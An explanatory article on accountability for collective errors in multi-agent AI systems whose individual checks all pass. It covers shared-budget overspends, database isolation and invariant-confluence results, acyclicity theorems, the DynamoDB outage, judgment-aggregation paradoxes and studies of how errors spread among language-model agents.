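# Accountability for collective errors in multi-agent AI systems whose parts all pass their checks

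## What a collective error is and what accountability for it requires

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents that work on one task or act in a shared environment. A collective error is a wrong or harmful joint result that occurs even though every agent passed the checks its operator set. Accountability for such an error requires an identifiable person or organisation that has to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Software engineering supplies the checks and records, while ethics, management and law deal with who is accountable.

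### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

An agent is a large language model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and act in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and begins again. A single prompt or a fixed sequence of model calls lacks this cycle. Two agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what the other does or knows, for example through a message, a function call or a file that both can edit.

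Many such systems have an orchestrator, the agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which one agent plans a piece of research and then creates other agents that search in parallel. Inside a company, the division often follows departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that takes on a new employee and must coordinate with agents that grant computer access and set up payroll. Deliberate connections of this sort were still rare in the firms that the Gradient Institute consulted for its 2026 report. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents. Agents that serve different employees may also interact by accident through a shared calendar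 or codebase.

A handoff is the passing of work, data or authority from one agent to another. Developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for programmers, uses it to mean that a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and contrasts this with a manager agent that calls specialists as tools and keeps ownership of the reply. Both arrangements involve handoffs in the wider sense, because work and data pass between agents in each.

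### The usual checks

Most checks in these systems are individual validations, which cover one agent, one output or one handoff rather than the whole system. The simplest is a format check. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a travel assistant that sends a booking agent a plain-text request for flights to Sydney. The request omits the departure airport and fare class, so the booking agent falls back on its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form with named fields, a format check would have caught the empty ones and stopped the booking until someone filled them in.

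Other validations test content. A range check tests whether a number falls within its permitted limits. A unit test runs code on known inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A second language model can review the work of the first; Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls this arrangement "generator-verifier" and recommends it when quality is critical and the criteria are explicit. Permission checks establish whether an agent may take a given action, and the software can pause before sensitive actions until a person approves.

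According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks in its agent software run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle may run with neither. OpenAI recommends putting a check next to the tool that has the outside effect, such as the function that cancels an order. That closes the gap, but a check next to a purchasing tool normally still examines one purchase at a time.

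### Two purchasing agents and one budget

Things can go wrong even with full coverage, as a small example shows. The numbers come from *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a theoretical and experimental study of agent teams, but the orchestrator and the two suppliers are added here. A firm sets a budget of 10 for one job.

1. The firm's orchestrator, O, gives one part of the job to purchasing agent A and another part to purchasing agent B. The two agents come from different companies.
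2. A looks up the budget and reads "nothing spent". B looks it up before A has ordered anything and reads the same.
3. A orders goods for 6. A's validator compares 6 with 10 and passes the order.
4. B orders goods for 6. B's validator compares 6 with 10 and passes the order.
5. The orders total 12.

The firm is the principal here, because the agents act on its behalf. It is also the deployer, because it puts the system to use. The companies that developed A and B are the providers.

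Suppose instead that A orders goods for 16, and a fault in its validator turns 16 into 1.6, which passes. This is an ordinary mistake at a specific location, and a working validator there would have stopped it. In the original story, both validators work. Even if they were flawless, the total would still be 12, because neither has access to the other order. The overspend violates only a system-level rule, which is a condition on the combined state or result.

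Some collective errors are less clear-cut. An agent may put a false statement into a well-formed message, which the format check correctly passes, and later agents then build on the false statement. The result counts as a collective error because every check worked correctly, but unlike the purchasing case, it has a first wrong step that an investigator could find.

Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, state the gap between parts and whole exactly. Let each component *k* choose a decision *x<sub>k</sub>* from the set *F<sub>k</sub>* of decisions that satisfy its own constraints, and let *c<sub>k</sub>*(*x<sub>k</sub>*) be the amount that this decision takes from a shared resource of size *B*. All the components pass when every *x<sub>k</sub>* lies in its *F<sub>k</sub>*. The combined plan is feasible only if, in addition,

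*c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *c*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … ≤ *B*.

In the purchasing case, each order of 6 is within the limit of 10, but the two orders total 12, which exceeds it.

Dev and colleagues also measured how often this happens in a working application. They used three travel-planning components, for itinerary, budget and packing, each sound on its own. If a traveller wants four days in Lisbon for $2,800, the attractions in the itinerary and the flights and hotel in the budget plan draw on the same money. The study ran the components one after another on 2,728 requests for 88 trips. Among requests that had a budget and for which a feasible plan existed, the resulting plan broke a shared limit in 20.7%. The components were specialised planning programs, but when frontier language models orchestrated them, the plans still went over the money limit in 15–30% of cases.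 These rates should not be taken as typical of ordinary travel, because the study set each budget close to the trip's cheapest feasible price, and a looser budget is much easier to stay within.

Teams made up entirely of language-model agents fail in the same way. Heng gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a shared limit of 20 command runs. In all five trials, a small sample, the team exceeded the limit although no single command was a mistake.

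### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

Four different questions arise once the firm discovers that it has ordered goods for 12, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

Causation is a question of fact, and a cause need not be something one could sensibly blame. A's order is a cause of the overspend because without it the total would have been 6, and the same holds for B's order. The way O assigned the work also contributed, as did the fact that B looked at the budget before A placed its order.

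Responsibility involves a judgement. Bryson (2019), a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics, defines it as something a society assigns to individuals for their actions, and for inaction where the norm was to act. An employee whose job was to divide the budget between the two agents but who did not may thus be responsible for the overspend despite taking no step in the run. Bryson adds that societies differ in whom they hold responsible. A family may hold a dog responsible for where it relieves itself, but a government holds only legal persons responsible.

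Accountability means having to answer for something. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of a set of AI principles that many governments have endorsed, describes it as an expectation that guides conduct and allows people or organisations to explain why they decided and acted as they did. After a bad outcome, it also includes taking action to do better. The head of purchasing may be accountable for the 12 without having caused it or done anything wrong. An AI agent is poorly suited to being accountable because, as Reid and colleagues (2026) point out, nobody can sanction it, so a person or organisation has to answer for what the agent does.

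Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The firm may have to pay both sellers in full whatever went wrong inside its software, and it may have a claim against a provider. Neither the duty to pay nor the claim depends on whether anyone at the firm deserves blame.

The vocabulary of accountability varies, which causes confusion. The OECD observes that "responsibility" can also mean only a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and engineers often use "responsible component" in this sense. Saying that agent B was responsible for a failed run may mean only that the failure passed through B.

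### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Explaining an outcome takes evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an office agent that reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed details that should have stayed private. The company needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

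Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can establish whether the system followed its policy and who or what was responsible for any breach. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even excellent auditors can therefore fail to reach an answer if the system did not keep the evidence.

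Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they take accountability to mean that an auditor can reach a finding from evidence. The claim is too strong for accountability in the wider sense. A firm can name a manager who answers for its purchasing system, and that manager still has to answer if the logs disappear. But without the logs, the manager loses the ability to explain what the system did, which the OECD treats as a central part of accountability.

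By this definition, an audit compares behaviour with a stated policy. If the firm's only written rule is that no single order may exceed 10, an auditor who makes no mistakes will find two compliant orders and no violation in the purchasing case. The auditor can report the overspend as a violation only if the firm has already written a rule that limits the total for the job.

A trace is the record of one run, including every agent's steps, messages and tool calls. An audit trail is a lasting, protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. A trace that the firm can edit or delete may be enough for a programmer to fix a fault, but it is weak evidence in a dispute between the firm and the provider of B.

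### Why attribution fails

Reid and colleagues (2026) use "attribution" to mean working out which agents, and which principals behind them, caused an outcome. This mostly requires keeping records when there is a single agent, but they identify three mechanisms that can make it fail when there are several.

*The record is incomplete.* Suppose B's provider keeps its own logs and passes on only the final order. Investigators then cannot tell whether B read "nothing spent", or read "6 spent" and ordered anyway. The second would be an ordinary mistake by B, so they need the missing entry to determine what kind of failure this was. Better records solve this problem directly. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context, under an identifier for each running copy of an agent. Organisations that work together need an agreement as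 well as software to do this, because their logs stay separate unless they build a way to join them.

*The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.* Somewhere in a run of several thousand steps, O might rewrite the instructions for B and drop the sentence saying that the budget is shared. The rewritten text would be in the log, among many others that look just as harmless. Reid and colleagues say that better record-keeping deals with this problem too, even though they describe the record as already complete. Both claims can hold because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. Recording them would narrow the search, but it would still take analysis to find the agent and the step that caused the failed run, a task called failure attribution.

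*No decisive step exists.* In what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, harm emerges from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. In the purchasing case, for example, removing either order would have prevented the overspend, and each was reasonable given what the agent had read, so an investigator cannot single out one order as decisive. Additional logging cannot identify a decisive step where there was none. Reid and colleagues conclude that one can attribute such an outcome only to the participating agents as a set, which leaves open how to divide the blame among A, B and O. Good records are still needed to distinguish a case with no decisive step from one whose decisive step went unrecorded.

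Organisations can assign accountability without waiting for that division. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning it in advance to system owners, to those who approve actions or to those who run particular controls, so that it does not depend entirely on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. The firm could name one person who answers for the total spent on each job, whichever agent places the orders. For this to work, the firm must be able to trace each agent to the people behind it, which it cannot do if several departments' agents order through one shared account. Investigators may then identify agent A as the buyer and still not know whose authority it was using. Reid and colleagues regard this as an ordinary gap in controls that mature identity standards can already close.

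## Why checks on each part do not cover the whole

The purchasing agents overspent because two orders that were sound individually were unsound together. Sound parts can form an unsound whole in several other ways, and database researchers, computer scientists and philosophers had analysed most of them before language-model agents existed. Their results help show when checking the parts is enough, which matters for agents because most checks on them are local. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring agents while they run is the most mature way to enforce rules on them, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

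### A limit that no agent's view contains

Heng proves that independent checks on each agent's own spending can never protect a shared budget. Suppose two agents share a budget *B* of at least 1, and both start from a state in which nobody has spent anything. If each spends all of *B*, each purchase is valid from that state, but together they cost 2*B*. Searching the agents' records for contradictions does not help, because an order for 6 from A and an order for 6 from B do not contradict each other, even if their total exceeds the budget.

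Database engineers ran into this problem once many users could change the same data at once. They group reads and writes into transactions, which the database treats as units. Under the strictest setting, serializability, the result is always the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. If each transaction preserves a rule when run alone, a series of them does too, because each starts from the valid state the last one left. If the firm had put each agent's look-up and order into one such transaction, B would have found 4 left and could not have spent 6.

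Many databases offer a weaker setting that rejects fewer transactions. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as they stood when it started, and the database rejects its changes only if another transaction has changed the same item in the meantime. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an error that this setting allows, called write skew. Two transactions read the same data, each changes a different item, and together they break a rule that connects the items. The paper's example is a bank that lets a customer overdraw one account as long as the combined balance of the customer's accounts stays at zero or above. If two accounts hold 50 each, one transaction can take 90 from the first while another takes 90 from the second. Either withdrawal alone would leave a total of 10, but together they leave −80.

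Berenson and colleagues give an example even closer to the purchasing case. The tasks on a job may add up to at most 8 hours. Two transactions each read a total of 7 hours and each add a 1-hour task, bringing the total to 9. This is a "phantom" rather than write skew, because the transactions insert new entries instead of changing existing ones. The layout of the data can therefore determine whether the database detects a conflict. If the firm keeps its total spending in a single field that every order must update, A and B both write to that field and the database rejects the later change. If the firm stores each order as a new row and computes the total when needed, the database detects no conflict and both orders go through.

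Some commercial databases still have this weakness by design. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on one of Amazon's database systems, explains that the system offers only snapshot isolation. Most writes also involve reads, so a stricter setting would abort far more transactions. Under snapshot isolation, transactions can enforce fewer business rules on their own, so Amazon gives customers tools to work around the problem, such as table designs in which breaking a business rule forces two transactions to write to the same item.

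*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) identifies exactly when a database can maintain a rule about the state of its data, called an invariant, without coordination between its copies. Suppose two copies start from the same valid state, and each processes its own transactions and checks the invariant after every one. The transactions are *invariant confluent* if merging two such copies always gives a valid state. The paper proves that a system can keep its invariant, answer every request and bring its copies back together without coordination if and only if its transactions are invariant confluent.

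One half of the proof shows that if every merge is valid, each copy can check its own transactions and merge later. The other half supposes that two copies hold valid states whose merge is invalid, and that the connection between them is cut. Each copy receives a transaction that looks valid given its own data. If both copies accept, the merged state breaks the rule. To prevent this, one copy must refuse a transaction that looks valid or wait for the other, or the two must never merge.

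Whether the property holds depends on the combination of rule and operation. Under an upper limit on a total, subtractions pass the test but additions fail it. A and B could therefore cancel orders independently without risking going over budget, but they could not safely place orders independently. In a payroll example from Bailis and colleagues, deleting employees can never create a duplicate staff number, so a rule that numbers must be unique survives any set of simultaneous deletions. A rule that at least one employee must remain can be broken, because two copies can each delete a different one of the last two employees.

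Designers avoid coordination because it is slow. Bailis and colleagues calculated that a transaction that had to coordinate across eight of Amazon's data-centre locations around the world could run only slightly more than twice per second. A network delay of that size hardly matters to a firm whose agents place a few orders an hour. Strict turn-taking would cause a longer delay, because one agent may take several minutes between looking up the budget and placing an order, and the others would have to wait. Like an audit, confluence analysis covers only written rules.

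### Pairs that agree although the loop does not

Suppose a third purchasing agent, C, joins A and B, and each of them schedules a delivery for Monday or Tuesday. A's goods must arrive on the same day as B's, and B's on the same day as C's, because workers assemble each pair on the day it arrives. A's and C's goods must arrive on different days because the loading bay cannot hold both. Any two of these rules can be met together, but not all three, because the first two put A's and C's deliveries on the same day.

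A review of each pair can miss this if the agents compare the options still open to them. A and B find that both could deliver on Monday or both on Tuesday, and the other two pairs also find two workable combinations. Heng points out that once the agents commit to actual days, comparing those days catches the error, because at least one pair breaks its rule. But agents usually exchange plans, ranges and constraints, which describe what is possible.

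Atserias and Kolaitis (2025), in *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions*, express the same pattern in database tables. Write 0 for Monday and 1 for Tuesday, and let each table list the combinations that one rule allows:

- the table for A and B contains (0, 0) and (1, 1);
- the table for B and C contains (0, 0) and (1, 1);
- the table for A and C contains (0, 1) and (1, 0).

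Two tables are consistent if some larger table gives back both of them when one keeps only the relevant columns. Every pair passes here, because the column that two tables share contains 0 and 1 in both. But no table with all three columns gives back all three originals, since not even one row satisfies every rule. (Atserias and Kolaitis put the inequality on a different side of the triangle, which changes nothing.)

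*On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, 1983) shows when such a failure is impossible. Agreement between all pairs of tables guarantees agreement of the whole exactly when the pattern of shared columns is acyclic, as *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) restates the theorem. A pattern is acyclic if the tables can be arranged in a tree, a network without loops, so that the tables containing any given column form one connected piece of it. If no such arrangement exists, the tables can be filled so that every pair agrees but the whole does not. The mathematician Vorob'ev had proved the corresponding result for probability distributions in 1962, apparently unknown to the database researchers, and the 2020 paper derives both results from one theorem.

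If the tables form a tree, agreement between neighbours guarantees that we can choose matching rows from all of them. We can start with any row in one table and move outwards, finding a matching row in each new table because it agrees with the neighbour we came from. Any column the new table shares with the tables already visited also appears in that neighbour, so a row that matches the neighbour's row matches all the others too. In a loop, the last table's row has to match two neighbours at once, and the table may not contain such a row.

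In a multi-agent system, each table corresponds to what one agent knows or decides, and the shared columns correspond to what agents have in common. If a planner passes a specification to a coder, and the coder passes code to a tester, the chain is a tree. If the tester also receives acceptance criteria directly from the planner, the three pieces of shared information form a triangle instead of a tree, even though the work still flows in one direction. The organisation chart therefore does not reliably show whether the theorem applies. Heng notes that an orchestrator can restore the tree if it holds all the shared information and every other agent reconciles its work only with the orchestrator. An orchestrator that receives only summaries does not restore the tree.

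Checking groups larger than pairs does not solve the problem in general. Suppose ten agents in a ring must each choose a day, with nine neighbouring pairs required to choose the same day and the tenth pair required to choose different days. Any nine of these requirements can be met together, but all ten cannot, so every check that covers nine or fewer passes. If checks cover more requirements, up to some fixed number, a longer ring produces the same failure. Pairwise checks are enough for some problems with more structure, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone. If each of several agents offers one unbroken time window and every two windows overlap, then some moment lies in all of them. This is the simplest case of Helly's theorem, a result in geometry.

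Translation between formats creates loops too. In Heng's example, a design agent, a fabrication agent and a cost agent each record the length of the same beam in their own units. The design agent's 1 m becomes 1,000 mm. The conversion to inches divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gives 40 inches. The cost agent correctly converts 40 inches to metres and gets 1.016 m. A test that converts millimetres to inches and back with the same wrong factor would return 1,000 mm, so the faulty conversion can pass its own check. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the length the design agent sent with the length that came back.

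Unlike the delivery days, this case contains a plain mistake, which someone could have found by looking up the length of an inch, without going around the loop. Checking the loop is useful when nobody knows which conversion to doubt. By the general theorem, a set of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns each value unchanged. With *V* agents and *E* direct translations in a connected network, *E* − *V* + 1 comparisons are enough to establish this without testing every loop separately. A tester can fix the length at one agent, pass it along a tree that reaches all the others, and compare values at each link outside the tree. The three beam agents need one comparison, while ten agents that all translate directly for one another need 36.

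However, the numbers can be wrong even when the loop closes. If the cost agent also used 25 mm for an inch, the length would come back as exactly 1 m, but the workshop would still cut a 40-inch beam, which is 1.6 cm too long.

### Facts that no agent has

In the loop problem, the agents' views match no possible state of the world. The opposite problem occurs when their views match more than one. Suppose a machine takes one of three incompatible filters, *a*, *b* or *c*, and no record remains of which one. An agent ordering a filter sees the same information in all three cases, but each requires a different filter.

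Heng's "observation-aliasing" theorem generalises this. Let *x* be a state of the world, Ω(*x*) what the agent observes in that state, and *C*(*x*) the set of actions that are valid in it. A rule for choosing actions from observations can always pick a valid action if and only if, for every observation *y*, all the states with Ω(*x*) = *y* share at least one valid action. If a rule always picks a valid action, the one it picks for *y* must be valid in every state with Ω(*x*) = *y*, so those states share it. Conversely, if the states that produce each observation share a valid action, a rule that picks that action is always valid.

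The impossibility depends on which actions count as valid. If the agent may ask a technician to look at the machine, asking is valid in all three cases and the impossibility disappears. A system that forces its agents to act can therefore turn a harmless gap in knowledge into an unavoidable risk of error.

Guessing at random helps only to a limited extent. Suppose *k* states look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them. Since the agent sees the same thing in every state, it picks each action with the same probability in every state. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that it picks an action valid in state *i*. The valid sets do not overlap, so

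*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>k</sub>* ≤ 1,

and at least one of these probabilities is 1/*k* or less. For the filters, no strategy can guarantee a better chance than one in three. The bound loosens when valid actions overlap. If the first type of machine accepted *a* or *b*, the second *b* or *c*, and the third *a* or *c*, no single filter would suit all three, but a random choice would work two times out of three whatever the machine.

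Adding agents does not improve these odds unless one of them brings new information. The agents' messages depend only on what they have already observed and on chance, so if two different states produce the same observations, the discussion will run the same way in both, apart from chance. This agrees with Heng's experiments, in which models did not do significantly better than chance with longer reasoning or majority votes until they got access to the hidden fact. Learning only whether the machine is of the first type raises the guaranteed chance of success from one third to one half, and reaching certainty takes a second yes-or-no fact.

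The bound applies to guaranteed performance, and average performance can be much better. If 95% of the firm's machines take filter *a*, an agent that always orders *a* will be right 95% of the time. But it will be wrong every time it orders for one of the other machines, which may matter more to their owners than the average does.

A and B did not face this kind of impossibility, because between them they knew about both orders, and a message from one to the other could have revealed the problem. Heng classes such a case as a failure of protocol, because the necessary information existed but did not reach where it was needed. The theorem still explains why a better validator would not have helped. A validator given only an order and the limit of 10 cannot distinguish an unspent budget from one that other agents have spent entirely, so it can avoid passing invalid orders only by refusing every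 order. If its input also showed that at least one whole unit of the budget remained, but not how many, it could safely pass only orders for 1 unit.

### A check that was true when made

An agent can have all the information it needs and still act on it too late. This happened in the October 2025 outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database service, which arose in conventional automation without any language models. Other programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produced plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, worked independently in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of any one. Each took the latest plan and applied it to a list of endpoints,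 the network names customers use to reach the service.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It was, and the Enactor began to work through the endpoints, but it ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
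4. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. It relied on the check from step 1 and did not repeat it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The endpoint lost all its addresses.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a further plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, and engineers restored them at 2:25 a.m. the next day. By then, the failure had spread to services that depend on DynamoDB. The system that starts new virtual servers, for example, collapsed under its backlog. The whole event lasted until 2:20 p.m. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

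Every program worked as designed. Each change to an endpoint ran as a transaction, so endpoints received complete plans even when several Enactors competed. The first check was accurate, and the clean-up correctly identified the plan as old. AWS still rightly calls the cause a latent defect, because a design can be faulty even when every program follows it. Its engineers had designed the Enactor to check only once, at the start of a job that could, in rare circumstances, take long enough for the answer to change.

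Heng restates a classical result on how to avoid such errors. Suppose every proposed change lists the items it depended on and their versions, every write gives the item a new version, and the system checks these versions and makes the change in one indivisible step. Then the outcome is the same as if the participants had taken turns. The check and the change must be a single step because otherwise A and B could both look at the budget again at the same moment just before ordering, find nothing spent, and overspend as before.

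Language-model agents make the list of dependencies harder to compile, because an agent depends on everything in its context that influenced its decision, not just on a plan number as an Enactor does. If B reads a supplier's quote and places an order five turns later, the quote belongs on the list, even though the order form does not mention it. A validator that checks only the order form will still pass it after the supplier has raised the price.

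### Votes that contradict each other

Some systems have several agents review a piece of work, then follow the majority. This can go wrong even when every reviewer has full, current information and reasons without contradiction. Suppose three reviewers decide whether the firm should pay an invoice. They all accept the rule that the firm pays if and only if the goods arrived and the price matches the contract.

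| | Goods arrived? | Price matches? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers in each reviewer's row are consistent with the rule, but those in the majority row are not. A majority thinks the goods arrived and a majority thinks the price is right, but a majority votes against payment. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

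The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that a different way of counting votes cannot remove the problem. When a group has to judge two independent statements and their conjunction, no method can give every reviewer the same weight, treat every proposition in the same way, and always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent collective one. The votes in the table are enough to prove this for three reviewers. If all reviewers and all propositions count alike, only the number of votes for a proposition can matter. If two votes are enough, the group accepts that the goods arrived, that the price matches and that the firm should not pay, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the group does not accept that the goods arrived. Because it has to take a position, it accepts that they did not arrive,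 which has one vote. One vote is therefore enough, so the group also accepts that the firm should pay, which contradicts the rule for paying.

The firm has to drop one of the conditions. It pays if the reviewers vote only on the two facts and the software derives the decision, but not if they vote only on the decision. It could also let one reviewer decide, but it would lose the protection it wanted from having three. Whoever writes the code that counts the votes therefore decides whether the firm pays, possibly without realising it. The method also affects whether anyone can explain the result, because a manager who has to justify the refusal will find that most reviewers thought the goods had arrived and most thought the price was right.

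The dilemma needs a particular pattern of disagreement. With three reviewers and two facts, exactly one reviewer must accept both facts, and the other two must each reject a different one. If each answer were a coin toss, this would happen in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9% of the time. Real reviewers do not answer at random, and the contradiction cannot arise when they all agree on at least one of the facts.

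### When local checks are enough

The theorems show that local checks can fail under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. Whether A and B overspend depends on how close together they order and how much slack the budget has.

Local checks are enough to enforce many ordinary rules. Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier's order processing. They found that ten of its twelve rules are invariant confluent under the benchmark's own transactions, meaning that local checks alone can preserve them. A firm that sorts its rules this way could concentrate its system-level checks on the few that need them.

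Arranging shared information in a tree removes the loop problem but does not solve the others. A and B share no information, so there is no loop between them, but they still overspend. The tree theorem does not help because it guarantees only that the parts fit together, and no part contains the limit. Adding a ledger that records both agents' spending and enforces the limit solves this. Each agent shares one figure with the ledger, the pattern is still a tree, and agreement between each agent and the ledger guarantees that the total is within budget. Assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what each component relies on and what it provides, similarly let local checks guarantee properties of the whole, provided someone has written the right contracts.

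People may also disagree about whether the whole system has broken a rule. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a file and then delegates the work on it to a second agent. The run obeys the rule if the log shows that the first agent released the file before the second one started, but breaks it if the log shows the release only after the second agent had finished. Both logs are defensible descriptions of what happened, so whoever sets a system-level rule also has to decide how the system will record a handoff.

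## How errors spread and win agreement among language-model agents

The failures described so far can also occur in conventional software, as the DynamoDB outage did. Errors spread more easily and are harder to notice among language-model agents. Conventional programs mostly exchange numbers and codes, while these agents also exchange prose, in which a false statement can look just like a true one. Several agents may make the same mistake because their models are similar, and an agent that has the right answer may give it up when the others disagree.

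### One error in a pipeline

Suppose the firm has fixed its purchasing system by adding a ledger that enforces the limit of 10. A has ordered goods costing 6, so 4 remain. B's supplier quotes 4 for the goods plus 2 for delivery.

1. A reading agent summarises the quotation and writes "4, delivery included". Every required field is there, so the summary passes its format check.
2. B takes the summary as its input, compares 4 with the 4 left in the ledger, and places the order.
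3. A reviewing agent compares the order with the summary. The supplier, goods and price all match, so it approves.
4. The supplier sends an invoice for 6, and the job has cost 12.

The ledger correctly added the numbers it received, and the order matched the summary. The reviewing agent could have found the mistake only by opening the original quotation, which nobody had given it. By the end, an order, a ledger entry and an approval all showed the same price of 4, and all three depended on one misread line.

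*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in a team of coding agents that wrote a chess program. The program passed superficial checks, but the agents had not tested it against the rules of chess.

### What failed runs have in common

The chess program comes from the best-known attempt to classify such failures. Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. Six experts derived the types from 150 traces using grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers draw categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. The experts then labelled traces separately to test whether the definitions were clear. Their agreement was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed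 with the experts at 0.77, labelled most of the collection.

The 14 types fall into three groups. The first covers the design of the system and includes agents that disobey the task specification (11.8% of the recorded failures). The second, misalignment between agents, accounts for 32.3%. It includes agents that act on an unclear instruction instead of asking about it (6.8%) and agents that ignore what another agent told them (1.9%). The third group concerns verification. In 9.1% of the failures, an agent checked the work but approved it despite an error, as the reviewing agent did with B's order.

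These percentages describe one collection of traces, produced mainly with GPT-4 models, Claude, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, which newer models have all overtaken. Cemri and colleagues do not consider the list exhaustive. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in all these systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. MAST therefore misses failures that arise only between agents with different principals and private information, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent.

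MAST also cannot show what caused a particular run to fail, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that root causes are hard to verify. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs of newer models and found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs but only 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Incorrect verification is clearly associated with failure, but it also occurred in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, so finding it in a trace is not enough to explain why a run failed.

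### How far one error travels

Researchers can trace an error more closely when they know the right answer. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a chain of three agents in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles on 673 multiple-choice questions. Barrak then compared each agent's answer with the correct one to record when an agent fixed a mistake and when it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

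The planner mattered most. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time as planner, and Gemini 7.4%. Later agents repaired many of GPT-4o's mistakes. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, 22.8% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 9.1% when Claude and Gemini followed it. The three pipelines with Gemini as planner ended with 6.5–7.6% of answers wrong, about the same as Gemini's own error rate, so the later agents made almost no net difference there.

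Barrak also compared a plain chain of agents with one in which agents passed on their work in a consistent, validated format. On programming questions, the format raised the all-Claude pipeline's accuracy from 61.4% to 97.6%. On logic questions, no pipeline gained as much as 4 points. One explanation is that a good format prevents agents from losing or misreading each other's work but does little about mistakes in reasoning. Barrak could assign each failure to a stage only because the study had the correct answers, which firms usually lack while their agents are running.

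An error can also reach an agent by several routes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of a team's first agent and measured how many agents adopted it. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. Where an agent heard it from several others, repetition made adoption more likely. In the simplest version of this model, each of *n* upstream agents that repeat the error has the same chance *p* of passing it on, and the receiving agent adopts it with probability

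1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an agent has a 20% chance of adopting an error after seeing it in one source, three sources raise that chance to 49%. All three may be repeating the same original mistake, in which case the repetition makes the error more persuasive without adding evidence.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (November 2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much such errors affect the final answer. Teams built on three Qwen models answered questions that require facts from several documents, using six arrangements that included chains, votes and debates. Putting false facts into one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2–4 percentage points on average, while putting them into the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16–27 points. For the purchasing firm, this suggests that a false entry in O's instructions to everyone is much more dangerous than one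 in a message that only A receives.

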